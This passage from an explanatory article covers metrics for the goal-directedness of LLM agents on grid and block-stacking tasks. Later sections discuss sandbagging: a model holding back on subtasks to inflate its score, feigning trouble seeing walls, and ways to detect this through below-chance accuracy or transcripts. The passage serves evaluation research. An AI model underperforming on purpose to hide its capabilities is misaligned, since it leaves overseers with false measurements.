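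The limit also affects the share of correct moves in a failed run. Suppose an agent makes three correct moves on the example map and then goes back and forth between two cells. Every second move in the loop is correct because it undoes a wrong one. After 9 moves, 6 are correct, or 67%. After 60 moves, 31 are correct, or 52%. The agent's policy is the same in both cases, so results from studies with different limits are not directly comparable.

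### Faults in the build and how to spot them

Several faults in the build can look like facts about the agent:

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The grids are too easy | Different agents all score close to 100% |
| Unfinished reasoning counts as failure | Failures coincide with missing or incomplete answers, mostly on large, dense grids |
| Tokenisation makes the map hard to read | The agent gives wrong coordinates, and its errors change with the spacing or symbols |
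| The objective is underspecified | The agent usually arrives, but by a roundabout route |

GPT-OSS-20B made only optimal moves on the study's open grids, so those grids were too easy to distinguish it from a stronger agent. At density 1, 66.6% of its moves were optimal. Even fairly dense grids may be too easy for the strongest current models, which solved many mazes in Zhang and colleagues' tests. An evaluator can try a few grids first and make them larger or denser until the agents perform differently.

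An evaluator can easily mistake unfinished answers for a lack of ability, because unfinished answers and wrong moves both become more common as grids get harder. In Bai and colleagues' tests, 10% of GPT-4o's answers were incomplete or couldn't be read by the program, and these problems increased with grid size. Even infrequent failures add up over a long run. If an agent runs out of tokens on 5% of its moves, and the evaluator ends the run the first time this happens, an agent that makes no other errors will complete a 20-step path only 36% of the time. The evaluator should therefore record why each answer ended and report the unfinished ones separately. Arghal and colleagues have released their code and recorded runs, so others can check the scoring.

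Questions about positions, like those Zhang and colleagues asked, can reveal whether the agent is misreading the map. In Bai and colleagues' test with the X, the models mostly named the quarter that matched the position they had read, so their mistakes came mainly from misreading where the X was. If an agent gives the right coordinates but still moves the wrong way, the error is more likely to have another cause.

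An underspecified objective can make an agent that follows its instructions look less goal-directed than it is. If the prompt only asks the agent to reach the goal, an 8-step route on the example map satisfies the prompt, yet at least one of its moves will count as wrong. To check whether the prompt is causing such detours, the evaluator can add an instruction to take as few steps as possible, rerun the same grids and see whether the detours disappear.

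## Scoring the agent's moves against the optimal policy

With a distance map for each grid, an evaluator can check every move an agent makes. The simplest of the scores that Arghal and colleagues used is the success rate, the share of runs that end at the goal:

success rate = runs that reach the goal / all runs

This score is the same for an agent that stops one step short of the goal as for one that never leaves the start. With ten runs per grid, it also changes only in steps of 10 percentage points.

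Per-action accuracy is more detailed. It is the share of moves in a run that are optimal:

accuracy = optimal moves / all moves

Arghal and colleagues averaged accuracy over the runs on a grid, so a short run counts as much as a long one. Suppose an agent completes a six-step path with six correct moves, then reaches the nine-move limit on its next attempt with only six correct. Its average accuracy is 83%, although only 12 of its 15 moves, or 80%, were correct.

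### How accuracy relates to success

Suppose the shortest path has L steps, and an agent takes k steps away from the goal without ever bumping into a wall. It needs k extra steps to make up for them, so it arrives after L + 2k moves, of which L + k were optimal:

accuracy of a successful run = (L + k) / (L + 2k)

If an agent takes a single step away from the goal on a 6-step path, 7 of its 8 moves are optimal, for an accuracy of 88%. On a 20-step path, 21 of 22 moves are optimal, or 95%, so the same mistake lowers accuracy less when the path is longer.

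The limit of 1.5 L moves therefore means that a successful run has an accuracy of at least five sixths (83%) without bumps and at least two thirds with them.

Failed runs follow a similar rule. If the agent makes T moves, of which b are bumps, and ends d steps from the goal, then:

accuracy = 1/2 + (L − d − b) / (2T)

An agent that steps back and forth and ends where it began has an accuracy of 50%, so it helps to count loops as well.

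Luo and colleagues recorded the share of runs with at least one local loop, in which the agent alternates between two actions (A, B, A, B). On their partly hidden 5 by 5 grids, GPT-OSS-20B looped in 32.5% of runs and reached the goal in 54.6%. On an open map, looking for repeated cells is safer than looking for repeated moves, because an agent that goes up, right, up, right may be on a shortest path.

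### Estimating the agent's policy

Accuracy depends only on whether each move was right. Comparing the agent's policy with the optimal one also requires the probability of each move in each cell. Arghal and colleagues estimated these probabilities from move counts because token probabilities are close to 1 after reasoning.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found in *The Cost of Reasoning* that when models answered questions about images, reasoning usually made the answers more accurate but made the token probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In one example, a model gave a length as 3 inches when the correct answer was 2, and its confidence in 3 rose sharply as its reasoning converged on that answer. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average, so length alone does not explain the effect. Welch and colleagues think the cause is that the reasoning already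 contains the answer, which makes the answer easy to predict whether or not it is correct.

They also sampled ten answers to each question and measured how many agreed with the most common one. This level of agreement remained a reliable guide to which answers were right, and reasoning often made it more reliable. The tests did not involve navigation, but they support counting moves over repeated runs. On a grid, however, disagreement between runs does not always indicate doubt, because two different moves can both be optimal.

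### Entropy and divergence

Two further scores use the estimated policy. Policy entropy measures how varied the agent's choices are in a cell. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far they are from the optimal policy. For a given cell, let p(a) be the agent's probability of making move a, q(a) the optimal policy's probability, and m(a) the average of the two. Then, summing over the four moves:

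```
entropy    = − Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)
divergence = ½ Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a) / m(a)] + ½ Σ q(a) log₂ [q(a) / m(a)]
```

Moves with zero probability add nothing to the sum. Both scores use base-2 logarithms, so they are in bits. Entropy runs from 0, when the agent always makes the same move, to 2, when it makes all four equally often. The divergence is 0 when the two policies are identical and 1 when they have no moves in common.

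At the start of the open 4 by 4 map, where the optimal policy splits evenly between UP and RIGHT, an agent that always goes up has an accuracy of 1. Its average with the optimal policy is three quarters for UP and one quarter for RIGHT, so the two halves of the divergence come to 0.21 and 0.10, or 0.31 bits in total. Here are the scores for some other agents:

| Optimal moves | What the agent does | Accuracy | Entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
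|---|---|---|---|---|
| UP and RIGHT | UP half the time, RIGHT half the time | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| UP and RIGHT | always UP | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| UP and RIGHT | any of the four moves at random | 0.5 | 2 | 0.31 |
| RIGHT only | always RIGHT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| RIGHT only | RIGHT nine times in ten, otherwise LEFT | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| RIGHT only | RIGHT half the time, LEFT half the time | 0.5 | 1 | 0.31 |
| RIGHT only | always LEFT | 0 | 0 | 1 |

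In the tied cell, an agent that never makes a mistake can have the same divergence as one that moves at random. An evaluator who doesn't care which of the two good moves the agent prefers can avoid this by weighting them in the reference policy in the same proportions as the agent does. The agent that always goes up then has a divergence of 0. Entropy doesn't measure how good the moves are, since an agent that is always right and one that is always wrong can both have an entropy of 0.

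Both scores are also unreliable for cells with few visits. If an agent chooses evenly between UP and RIGHT, a single visit records only one of those moves, so the estimated entropy is 0 and the estimated divergence is 0.31 bits. After ten visits, the expected divergence falls to about 0.02 bits. Arghal and colleagues weighted all visited cells on a grid equally when averaging each score, so a cell that the agent passed through once counts as much as one it passed through in every run.

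Arghal and colleagues also calculated the expected calibration error. They sorted moves into ten groups by how often the agent chose them in a given cell, and compared that frequency with the share of moves in the group that were optimal. Ties distort this score in the opposite direction. An agent that chooses evenly between two optimal moves makes each one half the time, although both are always optimal, so its error is 0.5, while an agent that always goes up has an error of 0. They found that success rate, entropy and calibration error added little information beyond accuracy and divergence.

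### Allowing for lucky moves

A random agent picks an optimal move half the time in cells where two of the four moves are optimal, and a quarter of the time in cells where only one is. An open room contains both kinds of cell, and its chance accuracy averages 42% for grids of size 7 and 46% for grids of size 15. In a maze without loops, chance accuracy is 25%.

Accuracy can therefore fall with density even if the agent is just as good at finding the right move. An agent that knows the right move half the time and otherwise guesses will be right 73% of the time in a large open room, but only 63% in a maze.

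An evaluator can correct for this by measuring how much of the gap between chance and perfection the agent closes:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The chance level is the fraction of the four possible moves that are optimal, averaged over the agent's steps. The corrected score is 1 for an agent that is always right, 0 for one at the chance level and negative for one that does worse. Suppose an agent on the open 4 by 4 map goes up, down, up three times and then right three times. Seven of its eight moves are correct and the chance level along its route is 41%, so its corrected score is 0.79. An agent with seven correct moves out of eight in a corridor scores 0.83, because a random move is less likely to be correct there.

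The correction depends on whether the random agent can try to move into walls. If it chooses only among open neighbouring cells, the formula for failed runs gives it an accuracy of about 50% over a long aimless walk on any grid. With this baseline, the chance level hardly falls as density increases, so it no longer explains a fall in accuracy. Which baseline to use depends on whether the evaluator counts avoiding walls as part of the skill being measured.

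MacDermott and colleagues correct their measure of goal-directedness for chance by subtracting the score that random guessing would get when predicting the agent's moves. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69, while one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, or 28% of the maximum. The second mouse's accuracy, corrected for chance, would be 60%, so occasional mistakes lower the score more on their measure.

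They also tested the measure on a 4 by 10 grid with a cliff along one edge. The score fell towards zero as they replaced more of an optimal agent's moves with random ones. It also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, even though the agents stayed optimal, because more policies do well when the goal is easy to reach. By the same reasoning, a perfect run is weaker evidence in an open room than in a maze. On the open 4 by 4 map, 20 of the 4,096 possible sequences of six moves reach the goal, so a perfect run gives 7.7 bits of evidence against random movement. In a corridor of the same length, only one sequence reaches the goal, so a perfect run gives 12 bits.

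### How GPT-OSS-20B scored

Arghal and colleagues found that accuracy fell as grids became larger and denser. They averaged the results for size over all densities and the results for density over all sizes.

| Grid size | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.3% | 95.2% | 84.1% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

| Obstacle density | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
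| Accuracy | 100% | 94.5% | 88.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 66.6% |

Performance falls as grids get larger or denser, and in a poster on the study, Arghal and colleagues describe it as tracking difficulty "in a predictable way". The direction is consistent, but the decline is uneven. Well over half of the fall with size happens between sizes 9 and 11, and there is almost no difference between 13 and 15. More than half of the fall with density happens in the last step, from 0.8 to 1. That step removes the last circular paths, and so the last ties, and can make the route much longer.

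At density 1, the average accuracy is about the lowest a successful run can have. The agent must therefore have failed quite often, unless nearly all its successful runs had accuracy close to that minimum.

The lower chance level explains only part of the decline in accuracy. With a chance level of 25%, the corrected score at density 1 is 55%. An agent that knew the right move 55% of the time and guessed otherwise would be about 75% accurate at the chance level of an open room. The lower chance level could therefore account for roughly 9 of the 33 percentage points lost between density 0 and density 1, and worse choices would account for the rest. If the baseline is instead a random agent that avoids walls, the corrected score at density 1 is only 33%.

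Arghal and colleagues say in the study's repository that the agent's moves are optimal more often than chance. The averages support this under either baseline, even in the hardest mazes. An evaluator could use the released runs to calculate the chance level for the cells the agent visited.

Entropy and divergence both rose with grid size and wall density. Ties probably don't explain the rise with density, because adding walls makes them rarer, which should lower the divergence. They could explain part of the rise with size. In an open room, the share of tied cells grows from two thirds at size 7 to six sevenths at size 15, so an agent that habitually prefers one of several equally good moves has more chances to differ from the reference policy.

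As distance from the goal increased, accuracy fell and the divergence rose. Both trends were roughly linear up to about 20 steps and noisier after that. But distance is confounded with grid size and density. In an open room of size 15, no cell is more than 24 steps from the goal, so any longer distance must come from a grid with walls. When Arghal and colleagues separated the three factors, size and density had the most consistent effects, and distance had a significant effect only on grids of size 13 and 15.

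### Which agents would show the same decline

Arghal and colleagues regard the agent's sensitivity to difficulty, together with its insensitivity to changes such as rotating the grid, as initial evidence of goal-directedness. An agent that is trying to reach the goal but has limited ability should do worse as the task gets harder, but other kinds of agents might too.

Some agents head straight for the goal, ignore walls and get lost in the maze. Li and colleagues found that this was the most common way for models to fail when the prompt did not tell them to reason. All four models did worse on larger mazes. With instructions to reason step by step and mazes given as lists of connected cells, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 86% on 5 by 5 mazes to 42% on 9 by 9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 78% to 24%.

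The map with a wall just below the goal shows what happens to such an agent:

```
  0 1 2 3 4 5
0 # # # # # #
1 # _ _ _ G #
2 # _ _ _ # #
3 # _ _ _ _ #
4 # A _ _ _ #
5 # # # # # #
```

Suppose the agent always tries to get closer to the goal's row or column, and picks one at random when it could do either. Without the wall, it reaches the goal in six moves every time. With the wall, it reaches the goal within the nine-move limit in only 66% of runs. In most of the failed runs, it moves into the last column too early, reaches (3,4) and keeps trying to go up through the wall until it runs out of moves, so only three of its nine moves are correct.

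This agent would be perfect at density 0 and get worse as walls were added. It would also tend to do worse on larger walled grids and at greater distances, where more walls are in the way. Luo and colleagues, who used the same rule as a baseline, describe it as often effective but misleading when the agent has to take a detour.

Such an agent could reach 66.6% even in a maze without circular paths. Suppose it avoids bumping into walls, gets halfway to the goal, and then goes back and forth until it reaches the limit of 1.5 L moves. The formula for failed runs then gives an accuracy of 67%. We therefore cannot tell from the average at density 1 whether the agent plans its way through the maze, with some mistakes, or heads towards the goal until it gets stuck.

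An evaluator could settle this with the recorded runs by calculating accuracy separately for cells, such as (3,4) on the map above, where every optimal move is a detour (a step away from the goal's row or column). An agent that ignores walls will always be wrong in such cells, while one that plans should do much better there than chance. On a shortest path of L steps between two cells whose row and column distances add up to D, the share of steps that are detours is (L − D) / (2L), which is a quarter when L = 2D.

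Even if GPT-OSS-20B passed this test, other explanations would remain. An agent could make more mistakes as the number of walls grew because it misread the positions of some walls, because it made less effort when a maze looked difficult even though it could solve the hardest ones, or because it deliberately underperformed and wanted its mistakes to look natural. Accuracy would decline in the same way in each case, although only some of these agents would be using all their capabilities to reach the goal.

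If an agent could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, its moves should be good up to that distance and much worse beyond it. Instead, the agent's moves get worse roughly linearly with distance. Averaging over many grids could still hide a sharp drop if the agent's planning range were shorter among dense walls.

GPT-OSS-20B's 100% accuracy on open grids rules out more than the decline does. It excludes an agent that wanders at random, always favours the same direction or heads for a fixed corner wherever the goal is. It also excludes an agent that ignores the goal at a constant rate, unless that rate is very low. If the agent had ignored the goal and chosen at random on one move in twenty, its accuracy would have been about 97%. An accuracy that rounds to 100.0% allows no more than about one such move in a thousand. Any lack of commitment to the goal would therefore have to appear mainly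 when there are walls in the way.

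## Adjusting the score for what the agent is able to do

The chance-corrected score compares an agent with one that never makes a mistake. In the hardest mazes, GPT-OSS-20B closed 55% of the gap between chance and perfect play, but this figure doesn't show how much of the other 45% it could have closed. Everitt and colleagues replace perfect play with the best result the agent could achieve if it fully used its capabilities.

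### The formula

They measure performance by the return, the sum of the rewards an agent collects in a task. The score uses three average returns:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of capability − random return)

The random return is the return of an agent that picks each action with equal probability. As with the chance-corrected score, 0 means the agent performed at chance level. A score of 1 now means the agent did as well as it could, and a score above 1 would indicate that the evaluator has misjudged the agent's capability.

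If the return is accuracy and the agent is capable of perfect play, this is the same as the chance-corrected score. But if GPT-OSS-20B could choose at most 75% of its moves correctly at density 1, its score there would rise from 0.55 to 0.83. Arghal and colleagues did not estimate the model's actual maximum.

The formula fails for an agent with hardly any relevant capability. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a stone that craves cheese but cannot move. They suggest that a measure conditioned on capability could in theory handle such cases, since even the stone's best behaviour would be severely limited. But the stone's actual, random and best returns are all equal, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. For an agent barely better than chance, the score is too sensitive to small changes in success. If random moves succeed 8% of the time and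 full capability would give 12%, each percentage point of actual success changes the score by 0.25. The measure therefore works best on grids that the agent can solve fairly often.

### Estimating capability from subtasks

Everitt and colleagues estimate the return an agent would get if it used its full capability, since nobody can observe this directly. They divide a task into subtasks, test the model on each one separately, and simulate how well an agent with those skills would do on the whole task.

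They did this in Blocksworld, a text environment in which a model types commands to measure, pick up and stack blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. There were four main tasks:

- In Information Gathering, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It doesn't know their heights but can measure them as often as it likes. Each reading has a random error, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.
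- In Cognitive Effort, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible. It only has to state its answer.
- In Plan and Execute, the model also has to build these towers. Each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each reply from the environment has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
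- The Combined task is the same as Plan and Execute, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

The subtask for Information Gathering is to estimate the height of a single block. The researchers recorded the model's errors on this subtask and used them in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a process many times with random draws:

1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's runs on the main task.
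2. For each block, draw one of the recorded errors at random and add it to the true height.
3. Choose the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.
4. Record the true height of the tower they make.

They ran 10,000 simulations for each task and setting and averaged the results. For example, suppose the blocks are 9.4, 8.0 and 7.6 cm high and the simulation draws errors of −0.1, −0.3 and +0.4 cm. The estimates are then 9.3, 7.7 and 8.0 cm, so the simulated agent stacks the first and third blocks. Its tower is 17.0 cm high, 0.4 cm short of the best one.

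The two-tower tasks need more subtasks. The researchers tested how many arrangements of the blocks a model could list, how accurately it calculated their heights, and how well it picked the best one. For the tasks that involved building, they also asked it to build a particular arrangement. The simulated agent considers as many arrangements as the model could list and estimates their heights with the model's typical errors. It then uses those estimates to choose an arrangement, and makes the model's typical mistakes in choosing and building.

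### How the models did

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each model on every task and subtask with 3, 4 and 5 blocks, using 30 random seeds. Most models did not fully use their capabilities. No model clearly did so in the two tasks that required measuring, though the shortfalls of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were small enough that they could be due to chance.

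The shortfall often came from taking too few measurements. Every model measured blocks significantly less often during a larger task than when it only had to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, then built suboptimal towers without doing so. If two blocks are 8.0 and 8.5 cm high, one reading of each will put them in the wrong order a third of the time. With nine readings of each, this falls to a tenth.

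Taking few measurements can also be sensible, because a builder only needs to know which blocks are tallest. In another run, the same model measured each of four blocks once, took three more readings of each of the two that seemed tallest, and built the best possible tower. Measuring the other two again would probably have wasted time. But most models that measured less also built worse towers, and the score depends on the towers.

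The results also show that goal-directedness differs from performance. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes in Plan and Execute, but they scored very highly on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their performance on the subtasks predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they could build a given arrangement almost perfectly but did no better than the other models on the full task.

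The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues also had them build a tower that kept falling down, and counted rebuilding it as a sign of goal-directedness. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was similar on this task. The researchers take this as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only eight models, all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the Combined task shares its subtasks with the others. The researchers would like to see tests on hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

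Adding "really go for it" to the prompt modestly improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's results in Information Gathering, but they stayed far below what its performance on the subtasks predicted. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse, especially with five blocks. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry in five models on tasks such as programming and creative writing. Describing a task as meaningless or futile reliably reduced the models' effort and the quality of their work, while promises of a reward and other encouragement had mixed effects.

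An agent that doesn't improve with encouragement may still not be using its full ability. A discouraging prompt is more useful for checking the measure itself. If an evaluator discourages the agent on the full task but not on the subtasks, the agent's score should fall. If it doesn't, either the prompt had no effect or the measure doesn't detect changes in effort.

### Evidence from newer models

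No one appears to have directly replicated the tests on later models. Doing so might not reveal much, because the best models of early 2025 already scored close to the maximum. Studies of harder tasks suggest that newer models still often fail to gather enough information.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files containing planted defects. Each collection was small enough for every model to process at once. Even so, the agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of runs, and the most thorough model, Claude Fable 5, opened every file in only 47% of its runs. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, compared with 1.8% when they had not. They could therefore recognise most of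 the defects but often didn't read enough to find them.

This resembles the Blocksworld result, with two caveats. The researchers designed the file collections to make thorough review demanding, and simpler collections did not reliably produce the same behaviour. They also did not calculate how well each model would have done if it had fully used its capabilities.

Taking too few measurements can also result from poor judgement. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a budget of 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 simulated proteins. At each step, a model could measure a new protein or repeat an earlier measurement. On a generated set of proteins, Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% of its measurements for repeats and usually picked as its final choice a protein it had measured once. Claude Opus 4.7 used 75% for repeats and tried too few new proteins. All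 five models chose a worse protein than a simple scripted strategy that used about 24% for repeats.

Because the budget was fixed, Gemini 3.1 Pro could not save measurements by skipping repeats, so it probably misjudged how to use them. In Blocksworld, where models could stop measuring at any time, the same kind of misjudgement would look like a lack of effort. The height subtask might not reveal it, since a model might know how to estimate one height accurately but not how accurate its estimates have to be to pick the best tower.

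### What a full view can hide

Several models made full use of their capabilities in Cognitive Effort, where they knew the heights, but none clearly did when they had to measure them. A fully observable grid is more like the first case, so it may remove the part of the task most likely to reveal a lack of effort.

A test can still reveal some shortfalls when the agent has all the information. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, for example, fell short in Plan and Execute even though they knew the heights. But a high score on a fully visible grid is only weak evidence that the agent would fully pursue a goal if it had to collect the information itself.

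An evaluator could test this by running the same grids with the printed map replaced by a command that reveals any cell the agent asks about. The agent could use the command as often as it liked, so it would not have to walk around to explore. The evaluator could then compare the agent's results with those on the printed map, and check whether the agent had asked about the walls it ran into. If it had asked about a wall and still ran into it, the agent may have had trouble remembering or using the answers, which would point to a limit on its capability.

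### The same measure on a grid

To use the formula of Everitt and colleagues on a fully visible grid, an evaluator needs subtasks that cover reading the map and planning a route. The agent could, for example:

- give the coordinates of its own position and of the goal
- say whether a particular cell is open or a wall
- state a shortest path when the map comes as a list of connected cells, so that it doesn't have to read a drawing

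Let the return be 1 if the agent reaches the goal within the step limit and 0 otherwise, so that the average return is the success rate. The simulation could then work like this:

1. Take a grid from the real runs and add errors in the positions and walls at the rates found in the first two subtasks. This gives a misread map.
2. Choose a path on the misread map, making mistakes at the rate found in the third subtask.
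3. Take the first step of that path on the true grid.
4. Repeat from the new position until the simulated agent reaches the goal or the step limit.

Suppose random moves succeed in 8% of runs, the agent succeeds in 60%, and the simulation predicts 80%. The score is then (60 − 8) / (80 − 8), or 0.72, which means the agent achieved 72% of the improvement over chance that its skills should make possible. If the 60% comes from 100 runs, its 95% confidence interval is about 50 to 70%, which gives scores from 0.59 to 0.86. Uncertainty in the subtask results would widen that range.

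The prediction also depends on whether the agent repeats its mistakes. Suppose a 6-step path has one critical cell, where the agent mistakes the way ahead for a wall 20% of the time and turns back. It makes no other mistakes. The limit of nine moves allows one step away from the goal but not two. If the agent reads the map afresh at each move, it has to make the same mistake twice to fail, which happens in 4% of runs, so the prediction is 96%. If it makes the mistake every time on a fifth of the grids and never on the rest, the prediction is 80%. With an actual success rate of 80% and random success of 8%, the score would be 0.82 in the first case and 1 in the second. An evaluator can find out which case better describes the agent by asking it about the same cell several times.

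The evaluator should use the same reasoning effort for the subtasks and the full task. Arghal and colleagues chose a low setting for their grids. If the subtasks used a higher one, the evaluator would mistake the effect of the researchers' choice for a lack of effort by the agent.

Everitt and colleagues excluded runs in which a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. This rarely affected the larger and newer models. But on a grid, the same rule would remove the runs in which an agent goes back and forth without reaching the goal, so its score would be too high.

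### When the agent also holds back on the subtasks

Everything so far assumes that the agent tries its best on the subtasks. Suppose it answers some of them carelessly, or gives wrong answers on purpose, so that the simulation predicts 62% instead of 80%. Its behaviour on the full task stays the same, but its score rises from 0.72 to 0.96.

| What the agent does | Actual success | Predicted success | Score |
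|---|---|---|---|
| Tries on the subtasks, holds back on the full task | 60% | 80% | 0.72 |
| Holds back on both | 60% | 62% | 0.96 |
| Tries on both but is less capable | 60% | 62% | 0.96 |
| Holds back more on the subtasks than on the full task | 60% | 50% | 1.24 |

The second and third agents get identical results, although only one of them is doing its best. If the subtasks are the right ones and the simulation is sound, an agent that holds back on the subtasks can only raise its score. A low score is then still evidence that the agent has unused capability, but a high score may just mean that it held back on everything.

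Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes small subtasks require less goal-directedness than long tasks, which they find intuitively plausible. They also argue that if this assumption were false, either the models would have been fully goal-directed, or the longer text of the full task would explain why they did worse on it. To check the second possibility, they led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so the amount of text did not fully explain the worse results.

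This shows that many models applied their skills less fully on the long tasks than on the short ones, but they may not have done their best on the short ones either. In one height subtask, Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped after three measurements, although there was no limit. The researchers use the number of measurements in this subtask as a second indicator of goal-directedness, and models that took fewer generally scored lower on the main measure too. The capability estimates therefore already reflect some lack of effort, and the models may have had more unused ability than the scores suggest.

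The method also assumes that a model understands how the subtasks fit together. Otherwise, poor planning would look like a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues checked the models' records and found that they nearly always had the right approach, such as measuring the blocks before choosing which to stack. In the three two-tower tasks, some models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The single-conversation test doesn't settle whether models understand how the subtasks fit together, because it told them what to do next as well as lengthening the text. On a grid, the third subtask covers most of the planning, but an agent might still state a good path and then fail to follow it.

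A task may also be divisible in several ways, and one division might reveal a shortfall that another misses. Everitt and colleagues accept this and say the best evidence comes from tasks a model can solve only by using its full capabilities. They also note that they measured only how strongly models pursue the goal in the prompt. Models may have learned in training to keep their answers short or finish quickly, and these aims can conflict with careful measuring. The researchers compare this to how people and animals weigh their explicit goals against background ones such as saving energy. They still think it's worth knowing how strongly a model pursues the goal it was given.

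### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberately doing badly in an evaluation. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models can underperform selectively when told to, and that some have done so without being told. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because it is relative to the model's capability, which may be unknown. The measure of Everitt and colleagues also depends on that capability.

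In an experiment described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), researchers recorded models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and then told the models to aim for particular levels of accuracy. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to this kind of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). A model that can control its accuracy could match its performance on the subtasks to its performance on the full task. On a grid, it could act as if it had trouble seeing walls in both the subtasks and the full task.

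One way to detect an agent that hides what it knows is to look for scores below chance. Suppose an evaluator asks whether each of 100 cells is open, and half are walls. An agent that can't read the map and guesses should get about 50 right. Only about one such agent in 25,000 would get 30 or fewer, so an agent that scores this low probably knows many of the answers and is deliberately answering wrong.

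A test for below-chance accuracy would miss an agent that lowers its accuracy from 95% to 80%, which is still far above chance. It could also miss small models. *Below-Chance Blindness* reports that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer.

*Propensities Please* relies on the model's reasoning instead. In one scenario, the prompt gave the model a reason to do badly on data analysis questions. A wrong answer counted as sandbagging only if a second model read the full transcript and concluded that the error was deliberate. This method doesn't require an estimate of capability, but it depends on the transcript containing signs of the intention. On a grid, an evaluator can also compare the agent's performance on the subtasks and the full task one map at a time. If an agent repeatedly takes the only route through a maze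 but claims not to know which cells on that route are open, it is probably not answering as well as it can.

### Goal-directedness as predictability

MacDermott and colleagues call their measure, which scores how well a goal predicts an agent's moves, maximum entropy goal-directedness. The predictions come from a soft-optimal policy, which favours better moves without always choosing the best one:

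probability of move a = exp(β × value of a) / sum of exp(β × value) over all moves

The value of a move includes the rewards expected later. When the rationality parameter β is 0, all moves are equally likely. As β increases, the policy gets closer to always choosing the best move, and when β is negative, it favours bad moves. Among all policies with the same average reward, this policy is the most random, so it assumes as little else as possible about how the agent behaves.

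The evaluator looks for the β whose soft-optimal policy best predicts the agent's moves. This β also gives the policy the same average reward as the agent. The score is the sum, over all decisions, of the average log probability of the agent's move under this policy minus its log probability under random guessing.

Take a single choice among four moves, where one leads to the goal and the other three are equally bad. Random guessing gives each move a probability of a quarter. An agent that always picks the good move is perfectly predictable and scores log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Now suppose an agent picks the good move 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the good move is worth 1 and the others 0, the best β is about 1.95, which reproduces these probabilities exactly. The score is then:

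2 + 0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.1 = 0.64 bits

The score is the same whether the agent misread the map or didn't care where it went. MacDermott and colleagues allow for different levels of competence by letting β vary, so an agent doesn't have to be optimal to count as goal-directed. But a lower β brings the predictions closer to random guessing, so a less competent agent still gets a lower score.

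To see the difference from the capability-based measure, suppose the evaluator also asks each agent, as a separate subtask, which move leads to the goal:

| Agent | Good move in the task | Correct answer in the subtask | Maximum entropy score | Capability-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 2 bits | 1 |
| Misreads the map | 70% | 70% | 0.64 bits | 1 |
| Indifferent during the task | 70% | 100% | 0.64 bits | 0.6 |
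| Indifferent in both | 70% | 70% | 0.64 bits | 1 |

The capability-based score separates the second agent from the third if the third answers the subtask honestly. Neither measure separates the second from the fourth.

The experiment on the grid with a cliff has the same ambiguity, because the random moves that lowered the score could represent clumsiness or a lack of interest in the goal. In that grid, the agent gains 10 points for the goal and loses 10 for the cliff and 1 for every other square. A wind also pushes it one square too far up 30% of the time. The wind doesn't count against the agent in the same way as the random moves, because the score depends on the moves the agent chooses in each square, not on where the wind carries it.

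The maximum score depends on the size of the grid. A path of six moves with one good choice each can score up to 12 bits, and a path of twenty can score up to 40, so scores from different grids are not directly comparable. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that two almost identical policies can have very different scores. If they differ only at the starting cell, one may lead the agent through a corridor and the other through an open room, where its later choices reveal less.

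Their measure has the advantage of requiring no subtasks, although the evaluator must be able to run different policies in the environment. They also have a version for when the evaluator doesn't know the goal. They describe the score as the strength of the evidence for goal-directedness, so a low score doesn't show that an agent lacks a goal, which matters for an agent that struggles in mazes.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) compare a policy with large sets of other policies instead of with a single goal. They generated 10,000 random decision problems with ten states and four actions each. For half of the problems they found the optimal policy for a random set of rewards, and for the other half they used a random policy. They then trained a classifier to estimate the probability p that a policy belonged to the optimal group. The goal-directedness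 score is p / (1 − p), so a policy with p = 0.5 scores 1 and one with p = 0.9 scores 9.

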